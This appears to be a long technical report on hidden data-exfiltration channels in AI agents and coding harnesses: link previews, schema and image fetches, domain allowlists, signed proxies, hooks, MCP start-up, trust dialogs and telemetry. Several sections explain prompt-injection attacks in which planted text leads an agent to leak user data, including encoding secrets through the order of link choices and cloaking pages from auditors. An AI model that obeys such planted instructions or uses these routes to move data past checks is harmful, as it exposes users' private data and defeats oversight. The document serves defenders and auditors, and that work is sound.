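PromptArmor's test shows that this combination of agent and messaging program sends data without a click. It doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed, since that also depends on whether the model follows the planted text. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* lists Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio among the other platforms at risk. The public test site collects reports on such combinations, including ones that did not produce a preview, but its totals depend on which products visitors chose to test, so a low count for an agent may only mean that few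 people tried it.

### Files that an editor opens or checks

Programming editors also fetch data from the web. Many settings files use JSON, a text format for structured data, and a JSON file can include the web address of a schema, which describes the fields the file should contain. An editor that supports this downloads the schema to check the file and suggest values, which is convenient when a programmer wrote the address.

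Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, used to send a request by default whenever a new schema address was added to a JSON file, without asking the user. The agent could edit these files. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49150* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that a successful prompt injection could therefore use the request to send out other data the agent had access to. It rates the flaw as medium severity, at 5.9 out of 10. GCVE's *CVE-2025-49150* (2025), a copy of the underlying record, links to Cursor's own advisory. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 0.51.0.

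The transcript of such an attack would show an ordinary file edit. Removing every web tool from the agent and requiring approval for every shell command would not have stopped the download, because the editor made the request. An auditor would have found the channel in the editor's settings, under `json.schemaDownload.enable`.

Files that contain images create the same channel. When an editor displays a formatted version of a Markdown file written by an agent, it may download every image the file refers to. A program that draws diagrams from text can do the same if it accepts external images. In November 2025, a researcher reported that attackers could get data out of Antigravity, Google's coding editor, through Markdown images. According to Willison, the researcher said Google classed this as intended behaviour. However, Google's bug-reporting page listed data theft by prompt injection among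 the "known issues" that the company was working to fix.

An agent's output can also be displayed long after the agent has finished. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without approval. The emails could contain outside images, which the user's mail program requested when the user opened the message. These requests could leak data even though the email went only to someone who already had access to it. The image addresses could include download links from OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. Those links work without a further login, so a short address can expose an entire file.

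An auditor looking at Copilot Cowork's tools would have seen an email tool with one permitted recipient, but displaying the email could also send requests to the web host of any image in it.

### Turning previews and images off

The most direct defence is to stop the program from fetching anything. Slack lets an app do this for each message by setting two fields, `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media`, to false. Rehberger's article includes the two-line code change. The developer has to apply it wherever the app posts messages, and an agent that also uses Telegram or Discord needs a separate setting there. PromptArmor wants messaging companies to offer preview settings for individual chats and channels, so people could keep previews for each other's links and turn them off where an agent writes.

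Turning off previews stops the automatic leak, but the link remains, and a user who clicks it still sends the data. This mistake is easy to make because, as Rehberger notes, an attacker can hide the data in the address using invisible characters.

Turning off an agent's web search is not enough to cut it off from the web. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that Rovo, Atlassian's agent, could leak work tickets and internal documents without a click, despite an organisation's controls on web search.

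Better resistance to prompt injection would also reduce these leaks, but security people disagree about how much to rely on it. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because an attacker will keep looking for the remaining 1%, and that the easiest reliable fix is generally to remove the agent's ability to send data out. Reddy and Gujral conclude that no single measure is enough and recommend several layers. EchoLeak partly supports both views. The classifier failed, as Willison would expect of a safeguard that works by recognising attacks. But the link filter and the CSP, which were fixed rules of the kind Willison prefers, also failed, because each had a gap that an attacker could rely on.

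### Lists of allowed domains

A chat program that needs some outside images can load them only from a list of approved domains. This blocks the simplest attacks, including the one on HuggingChat. The list fails when an attacker can receive data through a domain on it, which has happened repeatedly. The table also includes lists that restrict an agent's own web traffic, because they have the same weakness.

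| Product | What the list allowed | How data could still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A Microsoft Teams service | The service fetched other addresses on request |
| Superhuman AI, an email assistant | A Google domain that hosts Google Forms | A form can save data from a plain request, and anyone can create a form |
| Salesforce Agentforce | A domain whose registration had expired | Researchers registered it and received the data |
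| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's own programming interface | The agent could upload files to an attacker's Anthropic account |
| Antigravity's browser tool | A public service for recording web requests | Anyone can open a log there and read it |
| Claude Code | Any name that began with a trusted one | Someone could register a longer name with the same beginning |

Willison describes the four cases between Copilot and Claude Code. Superhuman fixed its flaw, and Salesforce corrected its list and then stopped its agent from producing links to untrusted domains. The Claude Code flaw was a programming error in the check itself. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24052* explains that the software compared only the start of a domain name, which could have allowed automatic requests to an attacker's site without the user's consent. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111. According to Positive Technologies'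 *PT-2026-6486* (2026), users with automatic updates had already received the fix when the notice came out in February 2026.

In the other five cases, the software applied the list correctly, but the list was wrong. The people who wrote it had judged whether each domain's owner was trustworthy, but they also needed to check whether a stranger could use the domain to store, forward or collect data. This is hard to determine for a large company's domain, which may host hundreds of services, and the answer can change whenever the company launches another. Salesforce's mistake shows that even a company's list of its own domains needs regular checks.

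Many legitimate sites have addresses that immediately redirect visitors elsewhere, and OpenAI points out that checking only the first domain won't catch this. A program that follows redirects has to check every address in the chain.

Strict lists also create problems for users. OpenAI argues that people visit far more of the web than a short list can cover, and that frequent warnings train them to click through without reading. The problem with frequent warnings also applies to PromptArmor's suggestion that HuggingChat ask for approval before loading each outside image.

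### Fetching images through a proxy

An image proxy is a server that downloads pictures for the chat program. The user's browser contacts only the proxy, so the outside host doesn't learn the user's network address, and the operator can log and block downloads in one place.

A proxy alone does not protect the text in the address. If it fetches whatever address the model wrote, the outside host still receives the order number. The Teams service in EchoLeak was effectively a proxy of this kind, and it made the attack possible because its domain was approved but it fetched from a destination that was not.

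Reddy and Gujral list a signed proxy as a defence. In this design, the application attaches a cryptographic signature and an expiry time to each address it permits, and the proxy rejects any address without a valid signature. The model can write a new address but can't sign it. The protection fails if the application automatically signs every image address in every reply, because the proxy will then accept any image address the model writes.

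They also advise operators to make proxies reject private network addresses and long chains of redirects. Otherwise someone might use a proxy to reach servers inside the operator's network that outsiders can't contact directly.

Reddy and Gujral expect a signed proxy or a strict CSP to block the final, zero-click leak. They expect measures that only label untrusted text, or that keep outside material away from Copilot by default, to fail once an attack has reached that stage. They ran no experiments to test these predictions, but the predictions are plausible for this channel because the proxy and the CSP act on the request itself, while the other measures act before the model writes anything.

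### Restricting the exact address

OpenAI checks the whole address instead of the domain. It maintains an index of public web pages found by a crawler that has no access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT fetches an address automatically only if that exact address is in the index. Otherwise, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the address may contain information from the conversation.

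OpenAI reasons that an address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. An address with a customer's order number added to the end would almost certainly not be in the index, even if its domain were well known. OpenAI limits its claim to quiet leaks through the address itself. A public page can still contain false information or hostile instructions.

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Web fetch tool*, as of June 2026, Claude can use the tool to fetch an address only if the address has already appeared in a user's message, in certain tool results, or in the results of an earlier search or fetch. Anthropic's servers enforce this rule, so even a model manipulated by a prompt injection can't add private data to an address and fetch it.

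*The Memory Heist* (Paul, July 2026) described a way around the rule in the ordinary Claude chat app. The app adds a summary of the user's recent conversations to each new one, so even a fresh chat contains personal details. The rule let Claude open links on pages it had already fetched. A hostile site could offer many links, get the model to choose among them according to something it knew about the user, and then offer more. The site had supplied every link, and the order in which Claude opened them revealed the data. Paul obtained the user's name, home town and employer in this way.

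Fixed addresses don't prevent this, because a choice among n links can convey up to log₂ n bits of information. With 26 links, one for each letter, each choice conveys up to about 4.7 bits, and k choices in a row can spell any k-letter string. A six-letter surname takes six fetches. According to Anthropic's guide, developers can cap the number of fetches per request with `max_uses`, but there is no default cap. A cap of five would slow a leak by this method to five letters per request but wouldn't stop it.

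The hostile page was also hard to spot because the site showed the deceptive text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's fetching software (Willison, 2026, *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*). An auditor who opened the same address in a normal browser would have seen nothing wrong, and so needs a record of what the tool received.

Anthropic did not pay Paul a reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. It fixed the flaw by removing the tool's ability to follow links from pages it had fetched. As a result, Claude can no longer open a source linked in an article it has read unless the user supplies the address or a search returns it.

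The June guide predates that fix and covers the version of the tool that developers build into their own products. That version still permitted links from earlier fetches, so developers should check the current rule rather than assume the chat app's fix applies. Anthropic also offers an `allowed_domains` setting, which has the limits of any domain list, and recommends turning the tool off where data theft is a concern.

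Developers can weaken the rule by accident. When the tool appeared in September 2025, Willison pointed out that many applications paste emails or documents into the user's message before sending it to the model. Any address in that material then counts as one the user provided. An attacker who can get an address into an email still can't make Claude add private data to the address, but a request for that exact address would confirm that an agent had read the email.

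Any fetch reveals some information, however strict the rule. If an agent reads a patient's letter and then opens a public page about a rare disease, the page's host learns that someone asked about that disease. An address restriction can keep the patient's name out of the request, but the agent still has to request the page to read it.

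## Hooks and other code that runs automatically

A coding agent can run programs on a developer's computer before the developer has typed anything and without the model requesting them. Some are hooks, which the harness runs at set events. Others are MCP servers named in a project's settings, or programs such as Git that the harness itself calls. Much of what runs depends on files in the project folder, which may have come from a stranger.

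### What hooks are for

A model with instructions to tidy its code after every edit will usually follow them, but a hook does it every time. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, a report from the security company Check Point, list formatting as a common use, along with blocking changes to production files and giving the model feedback when its code breaks a project's conventions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a formatting hook works as follows:

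1. The developer adds an entry to a settings file. It names an event (a tool call has finished), a filter (only tools that edit files) and a handler (the formatting program).
2. The model requests an edit, and the harness makes it.
3. The harness finds that the event and the filter both match. It starts the handler and passes it a description of the call.
4. The formatter rewrites the file.
5. The harness reads the handler's output and continues.

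The model's tool list includes the editing tool but not the formatter, so the hook is an implicit channel, though a harmless one.

Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* also describes a hook that gives the model the project's to-do list at the start of a session, and another that approves a routine test command so that the developer doesn't have to. OpenAI's *Hooks*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, suggests using hooks to check prompts for accidentally pasted API keys or to send the conversation to a logging system. The logging hook can send out everything the user and the model write, and the tool list wouldn't show it.

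According to Anthropic, as of November 2026 a Claude Code hook can run a command, send a web request, call a tool on an MCP server, prompt a Claude model or start a subagent. An inventory that records only that a hook exists is therefore of little use. Hooks from settings files and plugins (installable bundles of extensions) also run when a subagent calls a tool, so an auditor can't assume they affect only the main conversation.

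### The order in which code runs

Claude Code displays a trust dialog when a user starts it in an unfamiliar folder. The project's own code shouldn't run until the user accepts, but several flaws have let it run earlier. The table divides a session into stages by what the user has approved.

| Moment | What can run | What the user has approved |
|---|---|---|
| Before trust | The harness's own start-up checks and, through flaws that Anthropic has since fixed, code from the project | Nothing, apart from starting the agent |
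| After trust, before the first prompt | Start-up hooks, local MCP servers, programs that the project's environment settings select | The folder, and sometimes individual hooks or servers |
| Around each tool call | Hooks that check, change, approve or follow up the call | The folder, and sometimes the call |
| End of a turn or session | Closing hooks, shutdown code in MCP servers | The folder |

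### Before the user trusts the project

Claude Code used to run Git before the user had answered the trust dialog. Nizry explains in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, a report from the code-analysis company Sonar, that Git reads a configuration file inside each project, and that some settings in that file name a program for Git to run. Starting Claude Code in a malicious project's folder was enough to run a program named in its configuration file, because Claude Code's routine status check used Git.

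Anthropic's first fix, in version 2.0.34, stopped the status check from running before the user trusted the project, but version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands at that stage. Nizry found that a project could use one of them to start a program too. Older versions of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code and JetBrains' programming editors had the same flaw, caused by the same status check and publicly recorded in 2021 and 2022.

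Nizry also found that Claude Code acted on some of the project's own settings before the user had approved the trust dialog. One setting names a script that supplies an API key, and Claude Code ran that script at start-up. A hook could also run before the dialog appeared. Anthropic had patched everything in the report by December 16, 2025, with version 2.0.71 fixing the remaining problems. The patches delay these operations until the user approves, which is safer than removing risky commands one at a time because Git has many settings and nobody is likely to anticipate every combination.

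Other programs can create the same vulnerability. Miggo's *CVE 2025 65099* describes a flaw involving Yarn, which installs packages for JavaScript projects. On machines with Yarn 3.0 or later, Claude Code could run a project's Yarn plugins before the user accepted the dialog. Anthropic has fixed this too.

Donenfeld and Vanunu found two more routes, both through settings that a project can include for the convenience of a team.

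The first, CVE-2025-59536, involved MCP servers. Many of these are programs on the user's machine, so connecting to one means starting it. Claude Code normally asked for approval first, but a project's settings could approve the project's own servers in advance. In the researchers' test, the server's start-up command opened a calculator on top of the trust dialog before anyone could have read it. Anthropic fixed this in September 2025 by preventing servers from starting until the user approves, regardless of the project's settings.

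The second, CVE-2026-21852, let a project redirect the model requests that Claude Code normally sends to Anthropic's servers. Some requests went out before the user had answered the trust dialog. They appeared to include file names and recent descriptions of code changes, and every one carried the user's full API key. A stolen key could give an attacker access to files that a whole team had stored with Anthropic. Since December 2025, Claude Code has sent no such requests until the user accepts the dialog.

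This last attack redirected traffic that Claude Code would have sent anyway. It didn't run any of the project's code, so an auditor who looked only for unfamiliar programs would have missed it.

### After trust, before the first prompt

Check Point's earliest finding, from July 2025, was that hooks ran without further approval once the user had accepted the trust dialog. Donenfeld and Vanunu gave a project a start-up hook that opened a calculator. According to the dialog, Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so they expected a second request for approval. Instead, the calculator opened as soon as they clicked to proceed.

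Anthropic responded with a clearer warning dialog. Start-up hooks could still run once the user accepted it, so the protection depended on users reading and understanding it.

OpenAI added a second approval to Codex for hooks. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) traces the change through three releases. Version 0.122.0 stopped untrusted projects from loading hooks. Version 0.129.0 started computing a hash, a short fingerprint, of each hook's exact definition and skipping the hook until the user had reviewed it. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at start-up. If someone edits the definition, the hash changes and Codex skips the hook until the user approves it again. Hooks that come with plugins go through the same review, but hooks that an organisation's administrators install do not.

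The hash covers only the hook's definition, which often just names a script stored elsewhere. Suppose a developer approves a hook that runs the project's formatting script after every edit. A week later, a colleague changes the script so that it also uploads the file. The definition hasn't changed, so its hash is the same, and Codex runs the new version of the script without another review. A careful reviewer has to read both the definition and the script, and reread the script whenever it changes.

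Datadog's researchers then looked for ways to run a project's code without a hook, and found one in Codex and another in Claude Code.

- **MCP start-up in Codex.** A project's configuration can define a local MCP server, including the program to start. Once the user trusted the project, Codex started that program immediately. Nobody had to call any of the server's tools, and the hook review did not apply because the project contained no hook.
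- **Environment settings in Claude Code.** These are named values that a program passes to the other programs it starts. One of them is the search path, a list of folders where the computer looks for a program. A project could change that list so that when Claude Code called Git at start-up, it ran a program from the project instead. The substitute could then call the real Git, and the session would continue normally.

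In both tests, the project's code ran without any output from the model or approval for a shell command. It would have run even with every tool on the model's list disabled.

Both tests began after the user had trusted the project, so neither bypassed the trust dialog. Anthropic has nevertheless added restrictions on environment values in project settings, in releases from the end of August, as Ishikawa (2026) reports in *Claude Code v2.1.250 to v2.1.251 Key Updates*. On Windows, Claude Code now also skips search-path entries that depend on the current folder when it looks for programs such as Git.

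Datadog points out that a list of blocked environment variables will always be incomplete, because any program can treat a variable as an instruction to run something. It recommends opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that contains no sensitive passwords or keys. The project's code may still run there, but there will be much less for it to steal.

### What trusting a folder means

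Anthropic holds that a user who trusts a folder has accepted everything in its configuration. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) reports that Anthropic took this position when it declined to treat a finding about MCP servers that started after the trust dialog as a vulnerability. Anthropic considered CVE-2025-59536 a flaw because code ran before the user accepted, but it considers code that runs afterwards to be within the permission the user gave. According to Datadog, Codex and Claude Code both tell developers to open only projects they trust.

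There is a good argument against asking developers to approve each setting separately. A developer who downloads a project usually intends to run it, or at least its tests, and that code can do anything the project's author likes. Separate approvals would add many more prompts without giving that developer much protection.

Datadog objects that whether to trust a project can be a "hard (impossible) call to make". Code can hide in hooks, skills, server definitions, editor tasks and ordinary program files, and a reviewer has to check them all because an attacker needs only one. Datadog cites a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects, which then ran code through Visual Studio Code.

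The objection is strongest when someone wants a coding agent to check whether a stranger's code is safe. The user may have to trust the folder before the agent can read it properly, so the code may run before the agent has checked it. The vendors' advice to open only trusted projects doesn't help someone who is still deciding whether to trust one.

Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic can decide where its security boundary lies, but argues that users can't give informed consent to something Claude Code's dialog doesn't mention. After Check Point's first report, Anthropic introduced a clearer warning that a project's MCP configuration could run code, and the dialog offered to open the folder without its MCP servers. Version 2.1 weakened that warning by asking only "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" without mentioning servers.

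Adversa AI compared four command-line agents in May 2026. All four could start a project's MCP servers as soon as the user trusted the folder, and their trust prompts defaulted to "yes".

| Agent | Does the trust dialog mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Gemini CLI's dialog gives users the most information. Google's *Trusted Folders* explains that the dialog also lists skills and changed settings, and flags dangerous settings, such as those that approve tools automatically. However, Google says the Trusted Folders feature is off by default, so users who haven't enabled it won't see the dialog.

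Claude Code has a separate approval prompt for servers in a project's MCP file. As of November 2026, Anthropic says that a project's own settings can't approve those servers until the user trusts the folder. After that, they can, so the user may not see a second prompt.

Many companies run agents automatically on proposed code changes, including some from outsiders. When Claude Code runs with no person present, it can't show its approval prompt, so it loads the project's MCP servers without asking for permission. Adversa AI tested this on its own project with a made-up secret in the environment, and an outside server received the secret seconds after the run began. The company advises against running Claude Code unattended on code changes from strangers. Where this can't be avoided, the machine should hold no valuable keys.

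Companies can also set rules that a project can't override. Claude Code and Codex both let administrators block all hooks except those the organisation manages. This restriction doesn't cover MCP servers or environment settings, which need their own rules. Adversa AI recommends a centrally managed settings file that blocks a project's MCP servers unless they are on an approved list.

### How common these settings are

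The largest survey of such settings comes from Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, a study of 3,171 public code projects by researchers at Red Hat. They classed 2,660 as assembled setups, which combine at least two kinds of component, such as skills and MCP configuration. The other 511 were collections of skills. The team scanned each project's files for three security exposures:

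| Exposure | Setups affected | Share of 2,660 |
|---|---|---|
| MCP package with no fixed version | 260 | 9.8% |
| Skill that approves a broad range of tools in advance | 101 | 3.8% |
| Settings that approve a broad range of commands | 67 | 2.5% |
| At least one of these | 409 | 15.4% |

A package is unpinned if the configuration names it without fixing a version, so the program that starts the server may download whichever version is current. If an attacker takes over the package and publishes a new version, a later session could run it even if nobody has changed the project. As with Codex's hook review, someone can approve a line of configuration without knowing what code it will run later. Pinning the version helps, although the package may depend on others that also need pinning.

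Only 1,063 of the setups had any MCP configuration, and 24.5% of those contained an unpinned package. This figure is more relevant than the 9.8% to someone who already uses MCP servers, because the 9.8% is based on a group that includes many setups with no MCP configuration, which could not have had the problem.

These figures cover what the files declare, not what ran. Kapner and colleagues didn't start the agents, so they can't tell how often a server started, whether anyone had trusted the project, or whether a sandbox limited the damage. A broad approval may also be deliberate. The sample favoured projects that advertise their agent tools, so 15.4% isn't an estimate for all projects, and private company setups may differ a lot.

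The researchers also found a mistake in their own method. Their scanner treated blanket approval of `find`, a program that searches for files, as approval to run almost anything, because `find` can run another program on each file it finds. But Claude Code does not automatically approve `find` commands that run other programs or delete files, even when the user has approved `find` in general.

The team had written a second program to check the scanner, and it contained the same mistake. It had confirmed 8,435 of the 8,547 findings on which it reached a result, but their agreement couldn't reveal an error in a rule that both programs followed. The researchers found the error by reading Claude Code's documentation, and removed 62 findings. This lowered the share of flagged setups from 18.9% to 18.3%, and a review of individual cases then lowered it to 17.9%. These percentages include three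 categories of formatting and missing-field problems.

The team did not test every remaining permission rule, so there may be other errors of this kind. They also did not measure how many real exposures the scanner missed. Any inventory built from settings files has the same problem, because the meaning of a setting depends on the program that reads it, and sometimes on the version.

### Around each tool call

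Hooks can run before and after the model's tool calls. A hook that runs before a call can block it, and in Claude Code and Codex it can also rewrite the input. For example, a company could use a hook to add a time limit to every test command. The command that runs then differs from the one the model requested, so an auditor needs a record of the final input to know what happened.

Hooks can also answer approval requests. In Codex, if one hook allows a request and none denies it, the action goes ahead and the user never sees the prompt. When a log marks an action as approved, the approval may therefore have come from a script rather than the user.

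Many people use hooks as safety checks. Hooks catch mistakes reasonably well, but they are less dependable against an attacker or a model that tries another route when blocked. OpenAI warns that Codex's hooks miss some shell calls and all web searches, and that the agent can often do equivalent work with another tool. Anthropic recommends using Claude Code's permission system for firm rules because the filter that matches hooks to particular commands is approximate.

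A broken check can also let the action through. If a Codex hook returns certain unsupported answers before a tool call, Codex reports an error and makes the call anyway. In Claude Code, a call can go ahead unchecked if the hook depends on an MCP server that isn't connected. A company that relies on a hook to block dangerous commands should also test what happens when the hook fails.

Hooks that run after a call can't undo it. They suit jobs such as formatting, where the original action was fine and its result only needs tidying.

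Hooks for the same event can also run at the same time. In Codex, one hook can't stop another from starting, so a logging hook may send the text of a command off the machine before a security hook rejects the command. Any password in that text would then leak even though the command was blocked.

### The end of a session

Both programs can run a hook at the end of each turn, for instance to check that the code meets the team's standards. Claude Code can also run one at the end of the whole session, which a developer could use to save a summary or delete temporary files.

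Local MCP servers may run their own code at this point. Claude Code signals each server to stop and, on macOS and Linux, forces it to close if it is still running half a second later. After the signal, the server can save its state or clean up files before it closes. The server's author wrote that code, and it runs without a request from the model.

Since version 2.1.304, Claude Code has supported long jobs that the agent starts and a remote MCP server runs, such as building software or exporting a report. These jobs can continue after the user exits Claude Code, so an auditor who stops watching at that point could miss the end of a job.

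### Files that become settings or instructions

An agent may have its most lasting effects by editing ordinary files. Editing a file is a declared action, but if the harness reads that file as settings, the edit can change what runs automatically from then on.

GitLab's security advisory database describes a serious flaw in Claude Code, CVE-2026-25725. Malicious code running inside Claude Code's sandbox could create a settings file and add hooks to it. When the user next started Claude Code, those hooks would run outside the sandbox with the user's normal privileges. Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

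According to Anthropic, Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits immediately, including changes to hooks and permissions, without waiting for a new session. This is convenient for a developer adjusting a hook, but an auditor who copies the settings at the start of a session may have an outdated copy an hour later.

Sometimes the harness itself makes a lasting change. If a user approves a shell command in Claude Code by choosing "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves a rule in a local settings file that lets later sessions in that project run the command without asking. Git normally ignores this file, so colleagues who review the project's shared settings won't see the rule. Two developers with identical copies of a project may therefore have agents with different permissions.

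Other software can also add hooks to an agent's settings. Datadog describes three malicious JavaScript packages that installed start-up hooks for Claude Code. The hooks ran each time someone reopened an affected project. Removing a package may not remove its hook, because the hook is in a separate settings file.

Instructions can persist in much the same way. Coding agents read files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` for standing guidance about a project, and an agent with an editing tool may be able to change them. A start-up hook can pass on text from other files too. Suppose a developer has a hook that gives the model the project's to-do list at the start of each session:

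1. On Monday, the agent reads a web page while researching a bug and adds a task to the list.
2. The developer closes the session.
3. On Tuesday, the hook reads the list and adds it to the new session's context.
4. The model treats the task as something the developer wants done.

If the web page contained a prompt injection, the task could be the attacker's instruction. Tuesday's transcript would show the task coming from the developer's to-do list, with no mention of the web page. To find the source, an auditor would have to check Monday's session or the file's history.

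An agent can also change what a hook does without changing any settings. If a hook runs a formatting script from the project after each edit, and the agent can modify that script, the next edit may run the agent's new code. Codex's review would not catch this, because the hook's definition hasn't changed since the user approved it. It is safest to keep hook scripts in a folder the agent can't write to, which also protects them from changes in the project.

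Claude Code can run a hook when it detects a change to a settings file, so a team can at least record those changes as they happen. This hook doesn't cover scripts or to-do lists. For those, an auditor can compare the files before and after a session and check whether the harness will later run anything that changed or give it to the model.

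## Telemetry and other background traffic

A coding agent contacts several servers during an ordinary session, even if the project has no hooks and the model never requests a tool. It has to reach the model provider to work. It may also report usage and errors to its vendor, check for updates and download settings.

| Traffic | What triggers it | What it usually carries | Who receives it | Default | How to stop it |
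|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model request | Every turn, plus side jobs such as autocomplete | The conversation, including tool results | The model provider, sometimes through the vendor's server | On | Run a model on the same machine |
| Usage statistics | A timer or a full batch of events | Tool names, durations, success or failure | The vendor or its analytics supplier | Usually on | A setting |
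| Error report | A crash or failed operation | Type of error, software versions | The vendor or an error-tracking company | Varies | Often a separate setting |
| Trace | Each step of a run | Durations and sizes, often prompts and tool results too | A collector that the framework or developer chose | On in OpenAI's Agents SDK, off in Codex | Turn off tracing, or leave out the content |
| Update check | Start-up or a daily timer | Version and operating system | The vendor or a package registry | Usually on | The update setting |
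| Feature settings | The program requests its current configuration | Little, but the reply can change what the program does | The vendor | Usually on | Sometimes a setting, otherwise a network rule |
| Address safety check | A web fetch | The host name | Anthropic, in the case of Claude Code | On | `skipWebFetchPreflight` |

### Model requests

Each time the framework runs the model, it sends the provider the conversation so far, including the results of earlier tool calls. If an agent reads a file that contains a password, the next request includes the password, and usually every later request does too. If a project redirects these requests, as in CVE-2026-21852, whoever receives them gets nearly everything the agent has read.

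For *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, Pye intercepted the traffic of seven coding agents between July and September 2025. Pye did the work for Chaser Systems, which sells controls on outgoing traffic. In the code editor Zed, requests grew from about 50 KB at the start of a session to over 200 KB by the end. Zed also sent the open file and recent changes after every few characters Pye typed, to get autocomplete suggestions.

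The model a user selects may not be the only one that receives data. Pye chose a Claude model in Junie, JetBrains' agent, but Junie also sent its steps to an OpenAI model to be summarised. All of Junie's prompts went through JetBrains' server. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, as of June 2026 Cursor requests also pass through the company's servers, even when users supply their own API key, because Cursor assembles the final prompt there.

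Some companies route model requests through a gateway, a proxy that logs them. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that ran alongside four agents for 93 days and recorded only 91 of 6,775 requests. The rest used subscription logins, which bypassed the gateway. This was a single small deployment, but subscription logins are common. In a separate test of 60 requests, the gateway recorded a MiniMax model while Claude Code's transcript listed a Claude model, so an auditor with only the transcript would have been wrong about which company received the prompts.

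Model requests can also carry information about the user's machine. ChinaTechNews' *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026) reported an allegation that several versions of Claude Code encoded the user's time zone and proxy details in the instructions sent to the model. The evidence in that report is thin, but *智谱ZCode偷传代码风波追踪*, by 林 and 郑, reports that in what appears to be the same case, an Anthropic engineer later confirmed a deliberate experiment. A firewall can't block such data separately because it travels inside a request the agent needs.

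### Metadata and content

Metadata records details of an event, such as which tool ran, how long it took and whether it failed. Content is the material itself, such as a prompt, a file or a tool's output. Usage statistics are mostly metadata, and vendors have ordinary reasons for wanting them. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains that Codex's metrics help the company detect faults and learn which features people use.

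Error reports can easily include sensitive data, because an error message may contain whatever the program was handling. When a task fails, CrewAI records only the type of error, such as `TimeoutError`, and leaves out the message because it could contain prompts, model output, file paths or credentials.

Telemetry can also reveal private information less obviously, through names. CrewAI collects the names of tools and the roles of agents, and warns developers not to put personal information in either. A company that gives an agent the role "Northwind merger analyst" would reveal the merger to CrewAI. Codex's metrics also include the names of hooks and skills.

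"Anonymous" statistics can still link one session to another. The Gemini CLI events that Pye intercepted included an identifier for the installation, and the Claude Code events included identifiers for the account and organisation.

The table covers usage statistics only, with the date of each vendor's documentation.

| Product | Default | What the vendor says it collects | How to turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|
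| Claude Code (May 2026) | On with Anthropic's own service, generally off through Amazon, Google or Microsoft | Speed, reliability and usage patterns, without code or file paths | `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` |
| Codex (May 2026) | On | Counts, durations, tool names and features in use, without shell commands | `enabled = false` under `[analytics]` |
| Gemini CLI (August 2026) | On | Tool names, durations, success and configuration, without arguments or results | `usageStatisticsEnabled: false` |
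| CrewAI (version 1.15.21, December 2026) | On | Agent roles, tool names, settings, durations and types of error | `CREWAI_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=true` |

These switches turn off less than they appear to. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code sends error reports to Sentry, an error-tracking company, and a separate setting, `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING`, turns them off. A broader setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC`, turns off both telemetry and error reports, but not the address safety check.

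Claude Code users can also send Anthropic an entire conversation, either with the `/feedback` command or by agreeing to a transcript upload request that may appear after a satisfaction survey. If they agree to the upload, Claude Code removes known kinds of API key but sends source code unchanged.

CrewAI has a setting, `share_crew`, that is off by default and adds task descriptions, inputs and outputs to its statistics. CrewAI's *Telemetry* also says that the opt-out accepts only certain values, such as `true` or `1`, and ignores anything else, so setting it to "disabled" leaves telemetry on.

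According to the same page, CrewAI keeps its own statistics separate from any monitoring the developer sets up, so neither receives the other's data. This protects the developer's data, but it also means the traffic to CrewAI never appears on the developer's monitoring dashboard, which could mislead an auditor.

### From a tool result to an outside collector

Traces contain far more content than statistics do. A trace consists of spans, each recording one step of a run, such as a tool call. Developers use traces to find out why an agent was slow or gave a wrong answer, which is hard without the prompts and results.

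OpenAI's Agents SDK sends traces to OpenAI by default. Suppose the shop from the earlier handoff example uses it, along with a policy that checks every tool call:

1. The model requests an order lookup and supplies the order number. The policy checks the request and allows it.
2. The tool returns the customer's name and address, which the SDK adds to the conversation.
3. The SDK writes a span for the lookup. By default, the span includes the tool's input and output.
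4. The SDK runs the model again and writes another span. This one includes the model's input, so it also contains the address.
5. A background component collects finished spans and sends them to OpenAI in batches. If the developer has connected another tracing service, that service can receive them too.

The only data the policy could check was an order number sent to the shop's own database. The policy doesn't run at step 5 because the export isn't a tool call. A rule against sending email outside the company wouldn't stop the export either. The conversation looks the same with tracing on or off.

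If the shop uses an OpenAI model, OpenAI has already received the address in the model request, and the trace gives it a second copy. If the shop uses another company's model, the trace sends the address to OpenAI as well, which the shop may not have considered.

Developers can set `trace_include_sensitive_data` to false, which keeps the spans but drops the inputs and outputs, or turn tracing off with `OPENAI_AGENTS_DISABLE_TRACING=1`. Some data may still appear in OpenAI's dashboard. In the forum post *Sensitive data in logs*, a user reported that the traces had disappeared but the data still showed up under "Logs". Those logs may record the model requests themselves, which OpenAI receives whether or not tracing is on.

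According to Sentry's *Data Privacy*, its integrations for tracing agents always send metadata. They also send prompts, model responses, tool arguments and tool results unless the developer turns this off. Hou and colleagues argue that tracing services generally assume customers can send prompts to a central collector, which is a bad assumption for coding agents because their prompts contain private code and credentials.

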